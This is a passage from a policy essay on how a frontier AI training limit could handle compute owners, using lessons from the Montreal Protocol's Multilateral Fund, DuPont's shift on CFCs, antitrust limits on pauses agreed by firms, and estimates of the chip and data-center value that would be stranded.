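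A later agreement with China added tougher conditions. In 2013 the Fund offered up to $385 million to end production of HCFCs, milder chemicals that had replaced CFCs in many products. China agreed to dismantle production lines that made HCFCs only for controlled uses. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* reported that plants that took the Fund's money couldn't switch to making HCFCs as an ingredient for other chemicals, which the treaty allows. China also had to retire idle capacity, according to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013), which made it harder to restart production later. The World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014) says the first $95 million depended on verified annual cuts.

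Factories that used HCFCs faced spot checks. One agreement, published by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, makes payments for sector plans depend on a random check of at least 5% of the manufacturing lines converted that year. The sample must also account for at least 10% of the sector's reduction in HCFC use. Suppose 100 lines are reported as converted, but ten still use HCFCs. A random check of five lines would miss all ten about 58% of the time. A larger sample would catch more cheating among the listed lines, but it would not detect an unlisted factory.

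### How scientists found the illegal CFC-11

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, and his colleagues announced that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, had risen. By 2010 all countries were supposed to have stopped making it for uses that release it into the air. According to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, emissions from 2014 to 2016 were more than 13,000 metric tons a year, or about 25%, above the 2002 to 2012 average.

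Researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Emissions there were about 7,000 metric tons a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Nature Asia reports that the likely cause was new, unreported production and use. Evidence also emerged in 2018 that 18 Chinese companies were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*

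China's environment ministry at first rejected the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties. Its inspectors found far less of the banned chemicals than the air measurements implied. Arrests, seizures and demolitions followed, according to idw, a German science news service. Global emissions then fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, conclude that the world seems to have avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. They also estimate that eastern China may hold up to 112,000 metric tons more CFC-11 than before 2013, in foam and other products that will leak for years.

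None of this shows that the companies the Fund had paid went back to making CFCs. The Fund had paid the known producers to stop, but foam makers still wanted a cheap gas, so anyone who could make it secretly had a market. A secret producer had no grant to lose, but the Chinese government did, because the HCFC agreement was still running. The Ozone Secretariat records that the Fund's committee reviewed China's monitoring and enforcement after the discovery. A fund that keeps paying a country for later stages of a phase-out therefore has some influence over how the country enforces the earlier ones.

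Detection took years and worked best where instruments happened to be downwind. NOAA's researchers could trace only about 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Multilateral Fund's *landmark decisions define 98th meeting executive committee* describes a $9.25 million program of three pilot projects for regional monitoring. But in November 2026 the treaty's members couldn't agree on how countries would host more stations.

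An AI fund would have an even harder time detecting violations, because training a model releases no gas that spreads around the world. Scher notes that an H100 uses about as much electricity as a home, so a data center with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town and is fairly easy to find. A cluster of 1,000 is much easier to hide. It could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, in about 12 days, so inspectors who took six years to notice would be far too late.

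### Making it costly to stay outside

Besides the Fund, the Protocol used trade restrictions to persuade hesitant countries to join. Article 4 required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and to stop exporting to them from 1993. Members also had to restrict imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member was exempt from these restrictions if it showed that it complied with the treaty's limits.

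A ban on trade with countries outside an agreement puts more pressure on them as more countries join. Suppose staying outside saves a country $50 million a year, but each trading partner that joins costs it $10 million a year in lost exports. The country is better off outside when three partners have joined, but better off joining once six have, and its joining then increases the pressure on the next country. South Korea, which depended heavily on exports of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, and many observers credit the trade measures. But the Fund was set up at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to countries' decisions.

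MIRI's draft already uses this idea, since its coalition would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Such a ban could have more force than the one on CFCs, because many countries knew how to make CFCs, while Scher estimates that about three factories make the main processing component of all the world's AI chips. But the ban would work mainly on states that have to import chips. The United States designs most of the best chips and China is building its own industry, so neither would depend on the coalition the way a small country would.

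It would also be hard to ban products made with prohibited AI. The Protocol's members considered restricting goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They decided this wasn't practical, partly because customs officers had no good way to detect such goods. Software written by a prohibited model would pose a similar problem.

### Why the fund doesn't fit the largest AI owners

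The Fund has never compensated rich companies. American and European chemical makers paid for their own transition. One of them, DuPont, came to support controls on CFCs for commercial reasons. Most of the losses from a frontier limit would fall on rich companies in the United States and China, but an AI agreement that copied the Protocol's rules exactly would give Amazon and Microsoft nothing.

Suppose the rules were changed to include American companies. Governments raise $100 billion, divided among them in the same shares as the UN budget, and pay it to chip owners in proportion to their holdings. The American government's share of the UN budget is 22%, so it would put in $22 billion. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing would receive about $71 billion. Other countries would be subsidizing some of the richest companies in the world with the remaining $49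 billion or so. If the American government paid for its own companies instead, there would be little reason to send the money through an international fund.

A fund the size of the Montreal Protocol's would also be much too small to pay off the AI industry. All the grants the Fund has made since 1991 would cover the losses on only about 15 clusters like the $1 billion one discussed earlier. Scher compares a CFC market of around $10 billion with Nvidia's market value of $4 trillion, which exaggerates the gap because it sets an industry's sales against a company's market value. Nvidia's sales in its last full financial year before his talk were about $130 billion, still 13 times the CFC market.

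CFCs also had substitutes. A refrigerator factory that switched to them still made refrigerators, and the Fund could calculate the extra cost from invoices. A developer that can't train a frontier model has no other way to make one. Some of the Fund's cost categories apply to AI, but they don't cover the loss that developers care about most.

| What the Fund can pay for | Closest equivalent under a frontier limit |
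|---|---|
| Converting existing plants | Removing fast connections between chips and installing monitoring equipment |
| Retraining staff | Moving researchers and technicians to permitted work |
| Higher running costs during a transition | Inspections and slower networks |
| Early retirement of plants that nothing replaces | Closing clusters that have no permitted use |
| Importing substitutes | Renting access to approved models |
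| Nothing for profit lost on future products | Profit from models that developers have not yet trained |

### What an AI fund could buy

A fund would be more useful for inspecting data centers and for helping states that own few chips. If monitoring equipment cost 1% as much as the chips it monitors, the $695 million that the Protocol's members agreed on in November would cover about 2.2 million H100s. The fund could also pay to develop the equipment. Scher says research on checking what chips are doing is at an early stage, and describes limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips as one promising method.

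The agreement on HCFCs suggests letting owners either close a cluster and give up the chips or convert it and keep the income from permitted work. Closing the $1 billion cluster would cost its owner $746 million, while converting it would cost $298 million plus the cost of the work. Closure therefore costs the fund at least twice as much, unless the conversion work is very expensive, but an empty building needs much less inspection. It would make sense to reserve closure for sites that inspectors can't monitor reliably.

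States with few chips need a different reason to join, because they have little to convert. Scher points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and received access to civilian nuclear power as a kind of compensation. The equivalent for AI would be access to approved models. A fund could build inference data centers in these countries or rent space in existing ones. At about $31,000 per H100, $695 million would buy about 22,000, or around 150 for each of the 144 countries that the Multilateral Fund has helped. Renting would avoid spreading hardware that could also train models, but a country might worry about relying on an American or Chinese data center that could cut it off.

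Renting would also give companies that redirect their data centers a new customer. The Multilateral Fund already has a similar effect. Kevin Fay, who leads an American industry coalition, has defended the fund partly because it promotes American technology abroad, according to E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*. But a fund with the Protocol's current budget of about $232 million a year could replace the income lost from only two $1 billion clusters. Cloud companies might welcome the business without changing their minds about the treaty.

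The closest published proposal is for a fund that would spread AI rather than limit it. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, recommended a Global Fund for AI to help poorer countries get computing power, data and training. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for such a fund, more than four times the Montreal Protocol's latest funding package. The fund would not compensate chip owners or require countries to accept a limit on frontier AI. Governments could add that condition by offering full benefits only to countries that let inspectors in.

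The fund would need to limit its support for workers. Paying the top companies' AI researchers to do other work, at the $5 billion a year calculated earlier, would cost more in one year than all the grants the Multilateral Fund has ever made. Helping construction workers and towns with half-built data centers would be cheaper. If a canceled project put 1,000 people out of work, giving each $50,000 for wages and retraining would cost $50 million. National governments already run such programs, so an international fund would mainly help poorer countries that couldn't afford their own.

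Contributions based on the UN scale of assessments would be the simplest way to finance the fund, but they would depend on votes in national parliaments. A levy on permitted AI services would be steadier. A 1% levy on $100 billion of yearly sales would raise $1 billion, over four times the Protocol's present annual budget, and companies still selling AI, rather than taxpayers, would pay it. But the levy would take money from the developers and cloud companies whose support the agreement needs, just when they had to stop frontier training. Governments could start the levy at a low rate and raise it only if a ban on new models and chips pushed up the prices these companies charged.

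## The case for letting firms profit from the limit

A levy on permitted AI services would cut the profits of companies whose support the agreement needs, while co-optation would raise those profits for as long as the limit lasted.

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year in profit without a limit and $60 million with one. A single payment of $200 million might win its consent, but once it had the money, repeal would still add $40 million a year to its profits. If the limit instead let the company earn $110 million a year, repeal would cost it $10 million a year, so it would have a reason to defend the limit. Its customers would pay the extra money through higher prices, rather than taxpayers paying it.

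### How DuPont changed sides

The best-known example is DuPont, which in the mid-1970s had more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) trace its changes in policy in *There's Money in the Air*. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but it lobbied Congress to wait for that research. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending its controls from aerosols to other uses, and DuPont helped set up a trade group to fight the plan. The political pressure then faded, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

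In September 1986, DuPont began supporting an international limit on CFC production. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve production by the end of the century. DuPont still opposed going further. In a letter of March 4, 1988, quoted in Greenpeace's hostile study *Du Pont*, the company's chairman told American senators that the evidence didn't show a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month, an expert panel reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

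### Science, regulation or profit

DuPont told Congress that it was responding to rapid advances in the science. That explains well its decision of March 1988, which came days after the panel's report, but it explains less well what the company did in 1986. DuPont's own scientists concluded that year that growing production would cause significant ozone loss, but researchers still disagreed about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

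Expected regulation better explains DuPont's support for a treaty in 1986. News of the ozone hole had revived the campaign against CFCs, and DuPont's environmental manager thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. Rules that applied only in America would have put DuPont at a disadvantage. American producers had already lost about 20% of the world market because of earlier restrictions on aerosols, while their European rivals kept producing. A treaty would bind those rivals too, and it was milder than the ten-year phase-out that the EPA wanted.

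DuPont also expected to make money. Overcapacity had kept inflation-adjusted CFC prices flat for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them. Customers wouldn't pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

Scarcity could also make the old product more profitable. Suppose a company makes 100 million pounds of a gas for 55 cents a pound and sells it for 60 cents, for a profit of $5 million. If governments halve every producer's output and the price rises to 90 cents, its profit rises to $17.5 million.

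Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed science, politics and economic incentives together. But DuPont had identified several replacements by the late 1970s and still fought controls in 1980, so the prospect of selling them wasn't enough to end its opposition. The main change by 1986 was that regulation had become likely. *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (Meckling, 2015) combines commercial prospects and the likelihood of regulation in a model of how companies respond to environmental rules.

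| | Company expects little regulation | Company expects regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The rule would cost it money | It opposes the rule | It hedges, for example by seeking a milder rule that also binds its rivals |
| The rule would make it money | It stays out of the fight | It supports the rule |

DuPont seems to have moved from opposing CFC limits to hedging in 1986, and then toward supporting them as its substitutes got closer to market. In January 1990 it still warned that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. The next year it urged the EPA to go faster. If AI companies behave the same way, offering them profits from a limit won't achieve much until they believe a limit is coming.

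Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) puts more weight on what happened after 1987. The Protocol's expert panels included engineers from companies that used CFCs, and the panels kept finding that users could give up the chemicals sooner than expected. This sometimes hurt DuPont, as when electronics makers began cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, which undercut the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed CFCs and restricted some substitutes. AI companies that know this history may want guarantees before they count on profits from a limit.

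Later events show that companies will spend money to defend a rule they profit from. In 2015 the EPA banned some uses of HFCs, coolants that had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but trap heat in the atmosphere, as JD Supra explains. An appeals court rejected part of the ban. Chemours, a DuPont spinoff, and its rival Honeywell both sold newer replacements for the banned coolants, and they unsuccessfully asked the Supreme Court to restore what the appeals court had rejected.

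### What AI companies could gain

A frontier limit could benefit AI companies in several ways, but no single gain would win over the whole industry.

| Possible gain | Who might support the limit | Who might still object |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from new rivals | Developers with popular models | Startups and late entrants |
| An end to costly training races | Developers with large training bills | Chip makers, and developers that expect to win the race |
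| Higher margins on existing models | Developers, and cloud companies that share their revenue | Business customers |
| Sales of monitoring hardware | Chip makers and network suppliers | Data center owners that have to buy it |
| Licensed access to a joint project | Late entrants | Developers that now lead |

The protection from rivals could be very strong. MIRI's draft treaty sets the ceiling so low that a new startup would probably never match the models already on sale.

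Developers could also save money by ending the training race. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year from existing models. A new model costs $4 billion to train and would take $5 billion in profit from a rival that didn't train one. If only one developer trains a new model, it earns $11 billion and the other earns $5 billion. If both do, their gains cancel out and each earns $6 billion. Whatever the other does, each developer earns more by training, but a limit that stopped both would save each of them $4 billion a year.

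However, this assumes that better models don't attract new customers. If the race also added $6 billion to each company's profits before training costs, each would earn $12 billion with the race and $10 billion without it. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company that believes this would probably want much more than higher margins on its current models.

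Some developers seem to want a slower race. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies and governments coordinate to slow progress. He argues that this would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" (Amodei, 2026). Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. But Amodei's plan wouldn't halt training, so their response doesn't show that they would accept a cap like MIRI's.

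Selling monitoring hardware wouldn't make up for what chip makers would lose. In the earlier example, freezing the world's stock of chips cut yearly sales from 200 units to 60. Adding monitoring equipment to all 300 existing units, at 1% of the price of the chips, would bring in only as much as selling three more units, and only once. Chip makers would gain much more if owners had to replace their chips with new ones that had monitoring built in, but that would give owners another reason to oppose the limit.

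A joint project could give late entrants a share of the gains. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a moratorium on developing advanced AI everywhere except at one international institution. If the institution licensed its models on equal terms, late entrants could sell them too. But licensed companies would then want it to train ever more capable models, which could undermine the limit.

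Higher prices would also increase the reward for cheating, because a secretly trained model would have few up-to-date competitors. The Internet Governance Project (2026) already expects states and companies to have strong incentives to break a moratorium. Letting companies profit from a limit therefore wouldn't remove the need for inspections.

### When the winners write the rules

A company that profits from a rule will want to influence it. Falkner (2005) notes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont and its British rival ICI helped shape governments' positions in the ozone negotiations. In 2017 the chief executive of Chemours met the head of the EPA to promote the company's new coolants, in which it had invested hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, the company also wanted help holding off more environmentally friendly alternatives.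 An AI developer might similarly defend a cap that kept newcomers out while opposing any rule that affected its own models.

Anthropic's draft AI bill shows how much influence a company can have over a bill's first draft. Anthropic had been showing the text to members of Congress before Politico published it on October 16, 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it could foresee a disaster in the near future that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

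Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress. Evaluators wouldn't need a license, so the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm to the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also override some state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards to replace them.

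Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see them as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the risk threshold came from California law. He also said that the power to block models needed protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody could. The company promised to revise the section on state laws. In December, Amodei said he hadn't read the text and that his staff had gone further than intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

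Mowshowitz thinks the section on blocking models put Anthropic's business interests first. Hashim suggests the company was mainly protecting itself from a government that had already targeted it. Either way, the draft is only indirect evidence about co-optation, because it has no training cap that Anthropic could profit from. But it does show that a company can publicly favor slowing down and still write rules that make its own models harder to stop.

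### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

If companies tried to avoid these problems by agreeing among themselves to pause, they could break American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that courts could treat a pause this way.

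Safety might not be a defense even if a court weighed benefits and harms. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead notes that a company could lawfully stop on its own initiative, but a pause works only if competitors commit to it and check on one another. Those commitments would also be evidence of an illegal agreement.

Four consumers have already sued, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow their products' improvement. They want triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that their case rests on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver. Altman then said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google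 DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill. Critics suspect the companies' motives, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

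An exemption from competition law would let companies set the terms of a pause, including terms that protect their profits. An American exemption also wouldn't protect them from competition law in Europe or elsewhere. If a law required companies to stop, they wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near term. A treaty could work the same way if each member passed a law to enforce it. American courts generally let competitors lobby together for a law, even one that would help them, so developers could ask for a binding limit without first agreeing to pause.

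### Keeping the profits under control

Governments could auction whatever the agreement rations, such as exceptional training runs or newly made chips. Suppose the treaty's technical body allowed ten large runs a year, each worth $2 billion more to a developer than it cost. Giving away the rights to these runs would hand developers $20 billion a year and encourage them to lobby for a larger share. An auction would send much of that money to governments. Europe already auctions carbon permits to power companies. An auction would also let late entrants bid. But the richest companies could buy every right, so governments should limit how many each company can hold and make the rights expire.

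Companies should be able to advise the body that sets the limit, but not vote on the limit. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels drew on industry engineers, while governments made the decisions. An AI agreement could also pay evaluators from a common levy and assign them to companies, so that evaluators wouldn't have to compete for developers' business. Neither measure would stop companies from lobbying their own governments. Under MIRI's draft, a company could block a change by persuading either Washington or Beijing to veto it.

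Governments could tax the profits that come from scarcity. When limits on CFC production pushed up prices, Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, which took some of the extra revenue producers would otherwise have kept. The same could work for AI. If a developer sells a billion hours of AI work a year at $1 an hour and a limit raises the price to $1.40, the developer gains $400 million a year. A tax of 30 cents an hour would take $300 million of that and leave $100 million. If the limit fixes the supply, the developer can't easily pass the tax on, because customers are already paying as much as they are willing to pay.

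A tax that took the full $400 million would leave the developer with no extra profit to defend. Even without a tax, the developer would want repeal if it expected to earn more than $400 million a year from its next model.

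## How much value a limit would strand

Whether governments pay the owners, exempt them or let them profit from scarcity, they need to know roughly how much the owners would lose. People confuse four different sums, and the answer can be near $100 billion or several trillion dollars depending on which one they count.

| Sum | Recent size | Should compensation cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciated cost of chips and buildings | About $1 trillion for the largest American cloud companies | Yes, for the part that permitted work can't earn back |
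| Promises to buy or rent computing later | $900.9 billion for Anthropic alone | Only the cost of getting out of them |
| Market value of companies | $1.75 trillion for Anthropic, $3.6 trillion for Nvidia | No |
| Benefits the public would forgo | Unknown, and growing each year | No, but it matters to whether a limit is worth having |

These figures overlap, so adding them up would count some of the same value more than once. When Anthropic rents a chip from Amazon, the chip is Amazon's asset, the rent is Anthropic's commitment, and both companies' share prices include the profit investors expect from the chip.

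### What the machines and buildings cost

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' AI capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026, including some leases and power contracts for capacity that doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capital spending to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world GDP.

Companies spend nearly all of this money before a data center earns anything. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. In June, the five biggest cloud companies were on course, by the third quarter, to spend more on construction and equipment than their operations brought in. They would have to borrow or use up savings to continue, so lenders would share in any loss.

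Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16 million of these were running, and the rest were waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the world's total would pass 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, and more than half of it would be less than a year old.

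Chip prices alone understate what owners have spent. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in Indiana, the largest Epoch AI knew of when it made the estimate, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $31,000 for an H100 alone. The chip costs in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leave out servers, networks and buildings. A scheme that compensated owners only for the price of their chips could miss more than a third of the investment.

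### Promises to rent more

Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments on November 2, 2026, and $900.9 billion eight days later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this before the end of 2030 ($70.7 billion of it in the year after September 30, 2026) and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Because much of the money is due years from now, the whole $900.9 billion is worth roughly $520 billion today, at the 10% discount rate used for the example cluster and assuming even payments within each period.

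Some of the commitments are also easy to end. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) found that $213.8 billion of the earlier total came with conditions or termination rights. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of a May 2026 deal in which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end it on 90 days' notice. The full contract would total about $45 billion over three years, but SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion, or three months of payments.

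Other contracts are much firmer. Reuters, in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, reported that an earlier, smaller set of commitments consisted largely of deals Anthropic couldn't cancel, and some agreements may require payment for unused capacity. The stated total also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

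Under a limit, Anthropic would lose only part of the value of a contract it can't cancel, because it would still need computing to serve its customers. Suppose a developer pays $100 million in rent and uses 60% of the capacity for customers. After a ban on training, it sublets the other 40%, which costs it $40 million, for $28 million. It loses $12 million, or 12% of the commitment. At the same rate, Anthropic would lose about $8.5 billion of the $70.7 billion due in its next year. If the contracts forbade subletting, it would lose about $28 billion, so governments could save a lot of money by overriding such clauses.

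Cancelling a contract moves most of the loss from the tenant to the owner, so governments should also avoid compensating both for the same loss. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a financing company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it. The financing company, its lenders, Broadcom and Anthropic could all document a claim for the same chips. Governments should pay only whoever bears the loss after the contracts and guarantees have taken effect.

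Anthropic may be better prepared for a slowdown than its commitments suggest. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the bottom tenth of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. But those forecasts probably didn't include a legal ban on its next model.

### What investors are paying for

Anthropic's shares started trading on November 19, 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company was worth $2.01 trillion just before noon and $1.75 trillion by the close. Microsoft was worth $3.8 trillion at the time, and SpaceX about $1.95 trillion.

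Most of Anthropic's price depends on expected growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level forever and the company kept a quarter of it as profit, that profit would be worth $170 billion at a 10% discount rate, about a tenth of the closing price. That profit margin would be a big improvement, since Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter.

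PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, calculated that the company's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%. It thought the fair value would drop by 70% to 81% if the margin fell below 35%. If a government insured share prices, it would be paying investors for expected sales that no customer had agreed to.

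Market value helps to predict opposition, because shareholders and employees with stock will fight to protect what they think their stock is worth, regardless of the chips' book value. Paying Anthropic for its lost computing income could be fair and still leave its investors more than a trillion dollars short of what they expected.

### What the public would miss

Most of the benefits people would get from better models don't appear in any company's accounts. Suppose a better model would save 100 million people $300 a year each and cost them $100 a year each. Without it, they would together lose $20 billion a year, on top of whatever the developer loses. Some losses would be much harder to price, such as the harm from a medicine arriving ten years late.

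Paying AI companies wouldn't make up for any of this, and the public would have to fund its own compensation through taxes. The size of the public's loss still matters when governments decide whether to have a limit and how long to keep it, because they have to weigh it against the lower risk of catastrophe. People would lose little in the first month, since existing models would stay available, but the loss would grow every year as those models fell further behind what people could have had. The hardware loss would shrink over time, because chips installed before the limit would lose most of their value within five or six years anyway.

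### Who uses the chips, and for what

Only some of the world's AI chips do work that a limit would stop. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Computing in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
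| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI business | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of those running worldwide if installation takes three months and about half if it takes six. This roughly matches Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half.

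Even the companies that own frontier labs use many of their chips for other work. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which includes renting chips to outsiders. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses a bit less than half of Google's total, and that Meta's lab uses about half of Meta's. Meta uses much of the rest to choose which posts and advertisements people see. A frontier limit wouldn't restrict this other work, so compensating Google or Meta in proportion to all their chips would be a mistake.

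AI labs vary widely in how they divide their computing between research and customers. OpenAI split its computing about equally between research (including training) and inference in 2025, after research took more the year before. Anthropic spent about 60% on research in 2025. Figures that Epoch AI collected for two smaller Chinese developers imply research shares of about 79% for MiniMax and 95% for Z.ai.

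The share of Anthropic's computing that goes to research has probably fallen since 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If 60% of that had still gone to research, serving customers would have cost about $4 billion, or less than 25% of that quarter's revenue, compared with about 60% in 2025. Anthropic could have cut its costs that much, but it seems more likely that serving customers now takes a larger share of its computing. If so, a limit would strand a smaller share than the 2025 figures suggest.

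*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on final training runs, which produce the models they release, with their total spending on computing for research. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

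If the five developers use half of the world's AI computing and half of that goes to research, their research and training takes about 25% of the total. If a tenth of the research spending goes to final training runs, those runs take about 2.5%. A limit could therefore displace between about 2.5% and 25% of the world's AI computing, depending on whether it stops only the largest runs or the experiments too.

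### A formula for the loss

The loss on chips and buildings can be estimated one year's purchases at a time and then added up:

*loss = cost of that year's purchases × share of life remaining × share of capacity affected × fraction of value lost in the best permitted use.*

The $1 billion cluster from earlier has 60% of its life remaining and would earn 40% less from permitted work. The limit affects all of it, so the formula gives $1 billion × 60% × 100% × 40%, or $240 million. Its market value fell by more, $298 million, because the cluster earns more than its depreciated cost implies. The formula is a little low for a profitable cluster, but a government can check it against invoices without forecasting earnings.

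Applying it to the largest American cloud companies requires estimates of their capital spending. Axios gives $700 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI says the spending has grown 70% a year, which implies about $410 billion for 2025 and $240 billion for 2024. The calculation assumes that the limit starts on January 1, 2027, that everything the companies buy lasts five years, and that they buy at an even rate through the year, so the average purchase from 2026 is six months old when the limit starts.

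| Year of purchase | Cost | Share of life remaining | Depreciated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $700 billion | 90% | $630 billion |
| 2025 | $410 billion | 70% | $287 billion |
| 2024 | $240 billion | 50% | $120 billion |
| Total | $1,350 billion | | $1,037 billion |

The figure for 2024 is too high because it includes ordinary data centers. Nvidia's worldwide sales of computing hardware were only $102.3 billion in the financial year that covered most of 2024, according to Epoch AI. But halving the 2024 figure would lower the total by only 6%, since most of the value is in newer equipment. The five-year life is too short for buildings, so it understates their remaining value.

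As a rough check on the original costs, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have cost $1 trillion to buy and house at $50,000 each. These companies spent $650 billion in 2024 and 2025, which implies about $915 billion worldwide if they account for 71% of the total.

### Three scenarios

In the mildest scenario, governments bar frontier training and the research behind it, and owners move the chips to inference. In the next, governments also cap new construction, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow. In the harshest, they shut all large clusters, as Yudkowsky proposed. The 25% comes from the shares of computing above, and the 40% comes from the example cluster. The other percentages are assumptions.

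| | Training barred | Construction capped too | Large clusters shut |
|---|---|---|---|
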